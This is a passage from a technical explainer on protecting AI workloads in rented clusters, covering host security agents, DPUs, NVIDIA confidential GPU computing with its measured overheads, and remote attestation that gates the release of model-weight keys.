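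Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within about an hour and a half, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. The outage was an accident and exposed no data, but an attacker who controlled the same update channel could have reached the same machines with the same privileges.

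CrowdStrike responded by adding checks to Falcon, releasing detection files in stages, and giving customers more control over when they receive them. Microsoft began working with security vendors on a way to run their products outside the Windows kernel, and in 2025 it announced a preview for selected vendors. AI clusters mostly run Linux, which the July update did not affect, but Red Hat had warned a month earlier that Falcon could crash some of its Linux systems.

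On Linux, eBPF reduces the risk of a crash. Houssel and colleagues explain that a kernel module from outside the main Linux project can corrupt memory or halt the system, and does not get the review that built-in code receives. The kernel rejects an eBPF program that might access memory unsafely or never finish. By default, though, only privileged users can load eBPF programs, so the agent needs those privileges, and an attacker who takes it over still gains extensive rights over the server.

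An agent with these rights may also miss an attack. Many agents read the details of a system call from the calling program's memory just before the kernel acts on them. A malicious program can change the details in between, so that the log shows a harmless file name while the kernel opens a different file. In one recent version of Linux, 282 of 407 system calls take at least one detail from the program's memory. Agents can resist this by using hooks deeper in the kernel, which examine the details after the kernel has copied them.

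Saving processor time can also concentrate risk. A proxy beside each program normally handles only that program's traffic, so a flaw in one proxy need not expose the others. Cilium and Istio Ambient save resources by using one agent per server instead. If several tenants share the server, an attacker who takes over the agent can interfere with every tenant's traffic.

### Moving enforcement to a network card

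Operators can also move some of these checks from the host to a DPU. NVIDIA's BlueField cards run their own operating system and can filter packets, encrypt connections and make remote storage look like a local disk. If the operator has configured the card to reject commands from the host, an attacker who escapes from a container and gains root access on the host can't switch off the card's filters.

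Large cloud providers have built similar hardware for their own servers. Amazon's Nitro cards handle network and storage traffic for virtual machines, apply the customer's firewall rules and encrypt data. Microsoft's Azure Boost moves network and storage work from the host to dedicated hardware.

A card can enforce rules about traffic between machines, but it can't monitor what happens inside the server. An operator who wants to know which program opened a file or started another program still needs a host agent. The card also needs software on the host to identify which of several containers sent a packet, and an attacker with root access could falsify that information. If two programs encrypt their connection end to end, the card can't read their requests unless it has the keys.

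DPUs are more promising for RDMA traffic, which still has to pass through a network card. But a DPU can control that traffic only if the server is wired to send it through the DPU. Many GPU servers use separate network cards for traffic between GPUs and reserve the DPU for storage and ordinary connections. NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the DPU or the network cards.

The savings are hard to estimate from vendors' claims. When NVIDIA announced BlueField-3 in 2021, it claimed that one card could provide services that would otherwise need up to 300 processor cores. That is a maximum for a favourable mix of tasks, and a server that uses two cores for security can recover only two. Amazon claims that Nitro leaves practically all of a server's processing power and memory to customers' virtual machines. Neither claim accounts for the price of the cards and their electricity, or for the work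 of patching another operating system on every server. The operator also has as many policies to maintain as before.

An organisation with its own data centre can give control of the DPUs to a different team from the one that runs the servers. In a rented cluster, the provider normally controls them. Amazon's customers choose their firewall rules through their accounts, but they can't log in to a Nitro card or replace its software. The same is true of Azure Boost.

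A DPU better protects the hospital from other tenants and from an attacker who has taken over the host, but it does little against the provider, which can change the card's rules and software. The card's firmware also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and a card inside the server may be able to read the host's memory directly unless the processor restricts its access.

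## How processors and GPUs keep data from the machine's operator

Confidential computing leaves the provider in control of the hypervisor, the host operating system and the network cards. The processor protects a customer's memory by encrypting it with a key that none of the provider's software can obtain.

Suppose the hospital has finished training its model and now runs it on a rented server. A doctor sends the model a prompt that contains a patient's test results. The prompt and the model's weights both have to reach the GPU, and different keys protect them along the way:

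| Where the data is | State of the data | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| On its way to the server | Encrypted | For the prompt, the doctor's device and the program in the virtual machine; for the weights, a key broker |
| The virtual machine's memory | Encrypted | The processor |
| The processor's cores and caches | Plain | No key |
| The link from processor to GPU | Encrypted | The GPU driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware |
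| GPU memory | Plain on Hopper and probably on the B200, behind access controls | No key |
| NVLink, if there are several GPUs | Plain on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Not specified in NVIDIA's white paper |

Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin are successive generations of NVIDIA hardware. The B200 is a Blackwell GPU.

### Inside the confidential VM

Most confidential virtual machines (VMs) rely on one of two processor features, Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) or AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Both encrypt data in a VM's private memory when the processor writes it to the memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor. The data is unencrypted inside the cores and caches because programs could not compute on it otherwise.

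The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, and it can stop the virtual machine at any moment. If it tries to read private memory, it gets ciphertext or an error. But encryption alone would not stop it from swapping two pages, which would make the hospital's program work on the wrong data. AMD's processors therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page. Intel's processors run the TDX module, a small program signed by Intel that controls how the hypervisor can change the virtual machine's memory. Each design adds some of the vendor's firmware to the trusted computing base.

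The doctor's prompt arrives over TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The provider's network card and hypervisor pass the encrypted packets to memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. The virtual machine copies them into its private memory and decrypts them there. This keeps the prompt from the provider only if the TLS connection ends inside the virtual machine. If it ends at the provider's load balancer, the provider can read the prompt before the virtual machine receives it.

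NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a design in which the protected virtual machine downloads the encrypted model weights and unpacks them itself, so the host never handles a readable copy. A key broker releases the decryption key only after the hardware has passed remote attestation.

### Across the link to the GPU

The GPU is a separate chip, usually connected to the processor by PCIe, the standard link for add-on devices. By default, a confidential VM blocks every device, including the GPU, from its private memory. NVIDIA moves data between the VM and the GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that holds only ciphertext (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

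When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver opens a session with the firmware inside the GPU. The two agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a line that others can read. The driver encrypts the prompt with the AES-256-GCM cipher and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer. The GPU fetches it over PCIe and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. The weights take the same route when the model loads, and the answer takes it in reverse.

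The cipher attaches a tag to each message, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the contents. Both ends also count the messages. If the host records a valid message and sends it again, decryption fails because the GPU's counter has advanced. The virtual machine and the GPU destroy their keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

A key needs replacing before its counter runs out. NVIDIA's software can do this automatically, but as of the August 2025 release notes, it did not yet support key replacement on Blackwell GPUs or in the eight-GPU mode for Hopper (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA warned that in the Hopper mode, an attacker with full control of the host could collect ciphertext and try to break the key. A program that exhausted the counter would crash. NVIDIA's remedy was to restart the confidential VM, which a long training job could do at a checkpoint.

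The bounce buffer also slows transfers, because the processor has to encrypt the data and make an extra copy. Two newer standards avoid this. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential VM admit a device to its protected area, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The GPU can then access the VM's private memory directly.

Nertney and Mandakolathur described this option for Blackwell in August 2025 and said it also needed support from the processor, firmware and driver. Almost a year later, it was still unavailable on the server that Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

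### Inside the GPU

Once the prompt and weights are in the GPU's memory, they depend on access controls for protection. When a Hopper GPU starts in confidential mode, one hardware firewall blocks the processor from the protected memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. Another blocks other GPUs from reaching that memory over NVLink.

A customer should assume that model weights are unencrypted in the memory of an H100 or B200, although this memory is much harder to tap than external chips because it is inside the same package as the processor. Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but NVIDIA's documents do not support this for the B200 they tested. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, and decryption once the data reaches protected memory. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes mention encrypted traffic to video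 memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips.

The provider could also try to reach customer data through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in each server that technicians use to update, restart and debug the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that misuse of this controller could be catastrophic. A GPU in confidential mode therefore blocks the controller from reaching customer data and gives it only basic information about the card's health. The GPU also disables the debugging port that engineers use to inspect the chip.

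### From eight GPUs to a rack

NVIDIA's three generations differ most in how they protect NVLink traffic between GPUs:

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA's own Vera |
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted through a bounce buffer | Encrypted through a bounce buffer; direct access announced | Encrypted over a direct chip-to-chip link |
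| GPU to GPU | Plain | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Status in October 2026 | Available | Available | Hardware in production |

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, one confidential VM gets all eight GPUs and the four NVLink switches that connect them. No other tenant has a GPU on these links, but the traffic is unencrypted, so someone who tapped the circuit board could read it. Blackwell prevents this by encrypting NVLink traffic.

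Blackwell also shows that a vendor can announce a feature well before the product supports it. The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential VM, with encrypted NVLink. But in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA allowed only one B200 per confidential VM. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could test all eight together.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, which combine Blackwell GPUs with its Grace processor, support confidential computing. NVIDIA lists the feature as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera in a comparison of the two processors. But according to a reply in a developer forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the lack of confidential computing on the GB10, a small chip that also combines an Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU, is specific to that chip, which suggests that the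 Grace racks may support it. A forum reply is weak evidence for protection across a whole rack, so customers should ask for confirmation before renting one.

Vera Rubin extends the protected area to the full rack. NVIDIA lists encryption for NVLink, PCIe, and the links between processors and GPUs, along with TDISP for attached devices. On a Hopper or Blackwell server, the customer trusts Intel or AMD to protect the virtual machine and NVIDIA to protect the GPU. On Vera Rubin, NVIDIA designs the processors, the GPUs, and the links between them, so one company's mistake or compromised key could affect the whole rack.

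NVIDIA now describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as "in full production", which means the company is making racks in quantity, but doesn't establish that cloud customers can already rent one with confidential mode enabled for all 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale, but the published measurements below come from Hopper and Blackwell and cannot confirm that.

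### Traffic that leaves the rack

VentureBeat writes that Vera Rubin "encrypts every bus" across its processors, GPUs and NVLink. Even if that is right, the protection ends at the network cards, so traffic to another rack needs separate encryption.

NVIDIA's ConnectX-9, the rack's network card, can encrypt traffic between GPUs with IPsec or PSP, another protocol for protecting network packets. This keeps data from the provider only if the provider doesn't hold the keys. Even if the confidential VM sets the keys, the hospital needs evidence about the card's firmware, because the card handles the data before encrypting it.

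Confidential mode also removes the usual fast route between servers, GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory without involving the processor. Asad and Grunseid explain that on their Blackwell server, data for another server must instead go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to the other processor, and then to the second GPU. The transfers between GPU and processor at each end use the encrypted bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid expect direct transfers to return once the GPU and the network card both support TDISP.

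The size of the protected group therefore matters for the hospital's training job, which needs 64 GPUs. On eight Blackwell servers with eight GPUs each, much of the job's traffic would take the slow route. One Vera Rubin rack has enough GPUs for the whole job, so they could exchange their results over encrypted NVLink, and only the patient records and checkpoints would have to cross the outside network. A larger job spread over several racks would again have to send some of its GPU traffic over the slow route.

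### AMD's and the cloud providers' own chips

AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a virtual machine paired with an NVIDIA GPU, but it does not by itself protect data sent to one of AMD's own GPUs. VentureBeat says both NVIDIA and AMD let customers verify trust cryptographically, but its description of Helios, AMD's competing rack, covers speed, memory and open standards and mentions no confidential mode. A customer would need AMD to specify which links Helios encrypts and what evidence its GPUs can sign before treating it as equivalent to NVIDIA's rack.

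Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, called TPU, Trainium and Maia respectively. Google uses TPUs in Private AI Compute, a protected service announced in November 2025 for AI features on its phones. Google runs this service for its own products, so it isn't evidence that customers can rent a TPU with the same protection.

The protection of a confidential VM on the host does not automatically extend to an accelerator. If the accelerator has no confidential mode, the weights lose their protection when the program sends them there. Even if a cloud provider's own chip, such as a TPU or Trainium, signed a statement about its state, the customer would still have to trust the provider, because the provider designed the chip.

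### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid ran AI models with and without protection on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. Within each pair of runs, they kept the same GPUs, model files and disks, and changed only the GPUs' confidential setting and whether the virtual machine used TDX. They restarted the server for each measurement because an early uncontrolled run had shown a 16% loss on a workload that actually lost 2%.

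Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have a commercial interest in a low figure. They do, however, publish the poor results with the good ones:

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
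| Inference on one GPU, stock software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The inference figures are losses of throughput, and the training figures are increases in the time per step. Asad and Grunseid put the achievable inference overhead at about 1–3%. Confidential mode barely affects computation inside the GPU or power consumption, and it takes 700 megabytes of the B200's 183 gigabytes of memory. The overhead comes mainly from sending commands from the processor to the GPU and data between GPUs.

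### The cost of each command

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a decode step, in which the processor launches many small programs on the GPU. In confidential mode, every launch command crosses an encrypted channel to a control processor inside the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch without confidential mode and 15.7 with it. They cite an earlier study of Hopper GPUs by Gu, Valdez and colleagues that found the same structure and also attributed the delay to the control path rather than to encrypting large amounts of data.

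A test program that imitates a decode step with about 181 launches shows how this adds up. The step took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it, about 2.4 times as long.

Multiplying 181 launches by 12 microseconds gives 2,172 microseconds, or about 58% of that gap. Asad and Grunseid model the overhead with this multiplication but do not break down the other 1,542 microseconds. They call 12 microseconds "a floor", and they measured about 31 microseconds per launch when the GPU belonged to a protected group of eight. The gap in the decode test averages about 20.5 microseconds per launch, but that test used one GPU, so the eight-GPU figure cannot be assumed to account for the difference.

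A CUDA graph removes most of this overhead. CUDA is NVIDIA's programming platform, and a graph records a series of launches so that the processor can submit them together. With the whole decode step in one graph, the step took 2,500 microseconds without protection and 2,589 with it, or 3.6% longer.

Real serving software rarely achieves this. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, splits the graph at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another). With a model of 9 billion parameters and eight requests at a time, confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid divide the added 2.28 milliseconds by 12 microseconds per launch, get about 185 launches, and report that this matches the number of pieces in vLLM's graph. The simple model therefore fits this run far better than it fits their test program, but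 in both cases fewer launches mean a smaller loss.

Stock versions of SGLang, another serving program, lose time for a different reason. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next step, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

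Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate worker thread, which reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. The "under 1%" result comes from the same patched software running a larger model, with 72 billion parameters. Each step takes longer on a larger model, so a fixed delay is a smaller share of the total. In ten more tests of that model with prompts and answers of different lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

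### The cost of each byte between GPUs

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs adds overhead that software cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 11–18% in NVLink bandwidth, depending on how the GPUs copied the data. They report a loss of about 10% for collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results. That figure seems too low, because the speeds they give fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of nearly 16%. The delay for small writes to another GPU rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

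How much this slows a model depends on how often its GPUs must wait for each other. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, so the GPUs must combine their results layer by layer. They exchange the most data while processing the prompt. Once the model starts generating the answer, each step handles only one new token per request, and most communication overlaps with other work.

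Confidential mode therefore reduces throughput by a larger percentage when answers are short. With eight GPUs, 32 simultaneous requests and 1,024-token prompts, the reduction was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. A chatbot that writes long explanations could come close to the headline figure, while a service that reads a patient's file and returns a one-line classification might lose much more throughput.

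These figures are somewhat noisy. For the same 2,048-token answers, the loss was 1.1% in one pass and 4.8% in another. Asad and Grunseid repeated this case five times with and without protection in each of two sessions, and got median losses of 2.8% and 3.6%. Their figure of about 3% is therefore much better supported than the results for other settings, most of which come from a single pass.

The operator can also split the model across fewer GPUs. Using four instead of eight reduced the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput. Another option is to leave the attention layers unsliced. With a 397-billion-parameter model arranged this way, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a smaller model whose attention layers were sliced, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew.

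Training has a higher overhead because GPUs constantly exchange data. For a 41-billion-parameter model using 16-bit numbers, the time per step rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. For a model of about 43 billion parameters, divided into specialised parts called experts, it rose from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds. The headline range of 10–13% excludes the 8-bit test, where the time rose from 14.5 to 18 seconds. Computation is faster with 8-bit numbers, so communication takes up a larger share of each step. Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit training for this reason.

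Loading a model is also slower. In one test, data copied from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, 150 gigabytes of weights would take about 43 seconds to load instead of three. The delay hardly matters for a model that stays in GPU memory for weeks, but it would noticeably slow a service that keeps switching between models.

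### What other tests found

NVIDIA's own results are similar to the tuned Blackwell figures. NVIDIA tested the same 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs under Intel TDX, using a version of SGLang that included the new copying method. Throughput fell by 1.0–3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens and by 2.0–7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of the unprotected speed, which describes the better end of this range. All the answers were 1,024 tokens long, so the test doesn't cover short answers, for which Asad and Grunseid found the largest performance losses.

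Tests on Hopper GPUs show much larger losses. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 under TDX and reported a throughput overhead of 35.0–62.8%. The overhead shrank as they increased the batch size from one request to 64. They attribute the overhead to the bounce buffer, whose delays matter less when the GPU has more work to do between transfers. Some of them work for Scontain, which sells confidential-computing software, or for the cloud provider STACKIT, so the study is independent of NVIDIA but not of the industry.

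The 35% overhead at the largest batch size is close to what Asad and Grunseid found with stock SGLang, despite the different hardware and software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) summarises earlier work on Hopper by Zhu, Yin and colleagues, which also identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead. It also cites Martinez Ibarra and colleagues, who found that confidential mode slowed switching between models and reduced throughput. A customer who enables confidential mode without updating the serving software could plausibly lose a third of the machine's capacity, while a tuned system might lose only a few percent.

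Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or confidential VM startup time, but Schambach and colleagues found that attesting the VM and its GPU took an average of 1.16 seconds. Their verifier ran on the same server, which avoided network delays, and they skipped some checks because their hardware was pre-production. Attestation would probably take longer in a real deployment, but NVIDIA notes that it normally happens once at startup and adds no time to individual requests.

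Asad and Grunseid also did not measure traffic between servers, which is a more serious omission. If the hospital's three-week training job slowed down by the same 10–13% as their eight-GPU tests, it would take two or three extra days. On eight separate Blackwell servers, however, the GPUs would also have to exchange results through the processors and bounce buffers, and the delay could be much longer.

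## How remote attestation checks a machine and releases a key

Confidential mode protects the hospital's model only if the rented server is using it. The hospital can't inspect the server, and the provider could start an ordinary VM and label it confidential. The key broker therefore withholds the key to the encrypted weights until the server passes remote attestation, in which a verifier compares signed statements from the processor and the GPU with values approved in advance.

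### Measuring software as it starts

A measurement is the hash of a piece of software. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value (48 bytes for SHA-384). Changing one bit of the file changes the value completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same value.

A computer loads several pieces of software in sequence, so the processor combines their measurements in a register. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

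new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

The sign ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero and the VM starts in three steps:

| Step | Software loaded | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware | R1 = hash(0 ‖ hash(firmware)) |
| 2 | Kernel | R2 = hash(R1 ‖ hash(kernel)) |
| 3 | File system | R3 = hash(R2 ‖ hash(file system)) |

The processor measures the firmware, and each component then measures the next before handing over control. If the provider substitutes a modified kernel, R2 changes, and so does R3. The modified kernel could record a false measurement for the file system, but the firmware has already recorded the kernel's own hash. To hide the change, the kernel would have to find an input that brings the register back to the expected value, which the hash function makes infeasible.

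Intel's TDX spreads this chain over several registers, according to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One register holds the firmware's measurement and can't change once the VM exists. Software can extend four others. In the system the paper describes, a single file contains the kernel, its start-up settings and the root hash of a tree that covers every block of the main file system. One short measurement of this file therefore covers the whole disk image, and the kernel can detect an altered block when reading it.

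The final register value doesn't show which measurements went into it, so the VM also sends an event log that lists them in order. The verifier recomputes the value from the log and checks that it matches the one the processor signed.

### Device keys and fresh evidence

The provider could make up a measurement, so the device has to sign it with a key the provider can't obtain. Schambach and colleagues describe how this works in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. Each chip contains a unique identity key. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from measurements of its boot hardware and signs the public half with the identity key. It then signs its report with the attestation key.

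The verifier follows these signatures back through a chain of certificates, from the attestation key to the identity key and then to NVIDIA. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. On an Intel processor, a small protected program on the host called the quoting enclave signs the VM's measurements, and the certificates lead back to Intel. Each chain ends at the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier has to accept on trust.

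An old report still has a valid signature, so the provider could record a report from a correctly configured server on Monday and present it on Friday for a different server. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the device includes it in the report it signs. Monday's report contains the wrong number, so the verifier rejects it. A valid signature on a report with the right nonce shows that a genuine device signed it after the verifier asked for it. The nonce does not tie the report to a particular network connection, which takes a further step.

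### The roles in an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for these exchanges. The document, also known as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It is informational rather than a standard, and it applies to any make of processor. In the hospital's case, the roles would look like this:

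| Role | Task | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The confidential VM and its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the devices | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | Hardware and software suppliers, and the hospital for its own program |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key broker |

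The attester sends its evidence to the verifier, either directly or through the relying party. The verifier checks it against the endorsements, the reference values and an appraisal policy, and issues an attestation result. The relying party then applies its own policy to that result to decide whether to release the key. A server may run exactly the right software and still not be entitled to the key because it belongs to another department.

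An attacker can target the verifier itself by sending it malformed evidence. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that every type of protected hardware has its own evidence format. Trustee, a widely used open-source verifier, already treats TDX and SEV-SNP on bare metal and on Microsoft's Azure cloud as four separate platforms. The code for each platform runs directly in the verifier and relies on large libraries written in C and C++, languages in which memory errors are common. A bug in the code for one platform could therefore compromise verification for all of them.

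Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose that the attester supply the checking code along with its evidence. The verifier runs that code in a sandbox and compares the code's hash with a reference value, as it would for any other software. In their tests, this took about as long as Trustee's own checks for Intel hardware and added less than 3 milliseconds for AMD. The relying party still has to decide whose checking code it accepts.

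### From an encrypted model to a running service

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for this process, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes*, last updated in June 2026. It is meant for AI companies whose models run on their customers' machines. The hospital has the same problem when it puts its own model on a rented server, where the operator it doesn't want to trust is the cloud provider.

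The architecture uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running Kubernetes workloads in TEEs. Kubernetes starts containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together. Confidential Containers normally uses software called Kata Containers to put each pod in its own small confidential VM.

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, preparation begins well before the server starts. The model's owner signs the container image that will serve the model, encrypts the weights and writes the rules for releasing the key. The reference values must also be in place. Kubernetes then assigns the pod to a suitable server, and Kata starts it inside a confidential VM whose software the processor measures.

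The serving program needs the key, so the Confidential Data Hub, a component inside the VM, requests it from the key broker. The Attestation Agent, also in the VM, obtains a nonce and collects evidence about the processor, the GPU, the VM's software, the container image and the policy that governs the container.

The verifier checks the processor and the GPU together, which is called composite attestation. Intel recommends this over checking the GPU alone because the processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data sent to it. A genuine GPU in confidential mode would give the hospital little protection if attached to an ordinary VM, because the provider could read the weights in the VM's memory before they reached the GPU. If the hospital checked only the processor, the VM might send the weights to an unprotected GPU.

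The key broker passes the evidence to the attestation service, which compares it with the reference values. For specialised hardware, the service can delegate part of the check to the manufacturer's service, such as NVIDIA's attestation service for GPUs. If everything matches, the key broker returns a token, which the Attestation Agent uses to request the specific key. The broker fetches the key from its store and sends it over an encrypted channel to the Confidential Data Hub, which passes it to the container (NVIDIA's blog post on AI factories describes these components). The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory, loads them onto the GPU and starts accepting requests.

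### When a check fails

A system fails closed if it withholds access whenever a check fails or can't be completed. An appraisal policy for the hospital's model might have four requirements. The version numbers here are invented:

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intel made the processor, NVIDIA made the GPU, and no certificate has been revoked | Both certificate chains are valid | Pass |
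| Debugging is off | Off | Pass |
| The GPU's firmware is version 12 or later | Version 11 | Fail |
| The container image has the approved hash | The hashes match | Pass |

The broker releases no key, even though three of the four checks succeeded. The VM may keep running, but it holds only encrypted weights. The hospital can wait for the provider to update the firmware, or it can change the policy to accept version 11.

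Debug mode has to be off because it can let the host read the VM's memory while the processor still produces validly signed reports. The minimum firmware version matters because old firmware is also genuine. According to Schambach and colleagues, the verifier reads the version from the GPU's report and then fetches NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for that version. Outdated firmware with a known flaw could therefore match the list for its version, unless NVIDIA has withdrawn that list or the policy sets a minimum.

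The refusal can come from several places. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* assigns them roughly as follows:

| What goes wrong | Component that refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pod's description omits the confidential setting | Kubernetes or the container software | The pod doesn't start |
| The GPU isn't in confidential mode | GPU management software or the attestation service | No start, or no key |
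| A hash doesn't match | Attestation service | No key |
| Certificates or reference values are missing or out of date | Attestation service | No key |
| The key is disabled, or the request breaks the release policy | Key broker | No key |

The provider runs Kubernetes and the GPU management software, so the checks in that software help an honest provider find mistakes but can't stop a dishonest one. Only the attestation service and the key broker protect the key, as long as the provider doesn't control them.

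Trustee denies requests by default. In a test set-up in NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a client that presents no valid evidence gets the reply "Access denied by policy". That reply is little help in repairing a server, so the reference architecture also calls for logging the mismatched measurement, expired certificate or rule behind each denial.

Before relying on attestation, operators have to test that failed checks block the key's release. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists deliberate faults that must all fail closed, including an altered VM image, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired certificate data.

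The list also includes an attempt to use "kubectl exec", a standard command that lets a Kubernetes administrator run programs inside a container. Schambach and colleagues warn that an administrator can use it to enter a confidential VM with full rights and read its data. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator's program runs inside the VM. NVIDIA's design blocks the command with a policy that is stored in the VM and included in the evidence. If the provider loosens the policy, its hash changes and the broker withholds the key. Schambach and colleagues instead release keys only to the attested application and disable the kernel features that would let an administrator copy its memory.

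Failing closed also makes the model depend on the broker. If the broker is down when the server restarts, the hospital's doctors lose the model until the broker is back up. NVIDIA leaves backup arrangements for Trustee to the operator. A copy of the model already running would presumably keep working, because its weights are already decrypted in memory. Disabling the key would therefore prevent the model from restarting without stopping a copy that is already running.

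### Where reference values come from

Attestation can show that software matches a reference value, but someone has to decide that the value is right. NVIDIA supplies the values for GPU firmware and drivers. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* notes that NVIDIA's cloud-based attestation service both maintains the firmware values and validates the evidence. The maker of the confidential-computing software supplies the image that starts inside the VM, and the hospital can hash its own container image.

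In NVIDIA's process, the software supplier and the platform operator register the reference values for the VM, the container image and the GPU. If the operator can register values without the hospital's approval, it can alter the VM image, register the new hash and pass attestation. The hospital should therefore approve each value itself.

A reproducible build makes that approval more meaningful. Yang and colleagues build their VM image so that the same source code always produces an identical file. An outsider can then rebuild the image, compare the hashes and know which source code a measurement represents. Without a reproducible build, the hospital knows only that its server runs the file the supplier published.

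Routine updates change the measurements, because even a one-line fix gives a file a new hash. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires operators to update the reference values after any change to the firmware, the driver or the key-release software before they release production keys again. For changes inside the VM, operators capture and approve new measurements and keep the old ones in case they need to reverse the update.

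If the provider updates the firmware before the new value is registered, any pod that restarts on that server cannot get its key. But if the old value stays on the list too long, for example so that the update can be reversed, a server still running the unpatched version will pass.

The number of reference values a verifier needs depends on how it checks the measurements. Suppose a cluster uses three firmware versions, four kernels and five file-system images. If the verifier compares only the final register value, it needs 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 reference values. If it reads the event log and checks each measurement separately, it needs 3 + 4 + 5 = 12.

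Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, a practitioner's critique, argues that the infrastructure to maintain reference values across a mixed fleet largely does not exist. This criticism applies to machines attested through a separate security chip, where every combination of firmware, bootloader and kernel matters. A confidential VM is easier to manage because its owner can use one standard image everywhere. The standards are still incomplete. A draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* adds detail on reference values because the topic was outside the working group's scope when it wrote RFC 9334.

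### Attesting individual pods

An operator can also put a whole Kubernetes server inside one confidential VM and run many pods in it. The launch measurements then cover the server's system software but not the pods, because nobody knows at launch which pods will run there. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI (which employs Asad and Grunseid), explains that two pods on the same server therefore produce the same attestation. If the key broker relied on launch measurements alone, either pod could fetch the other's key.

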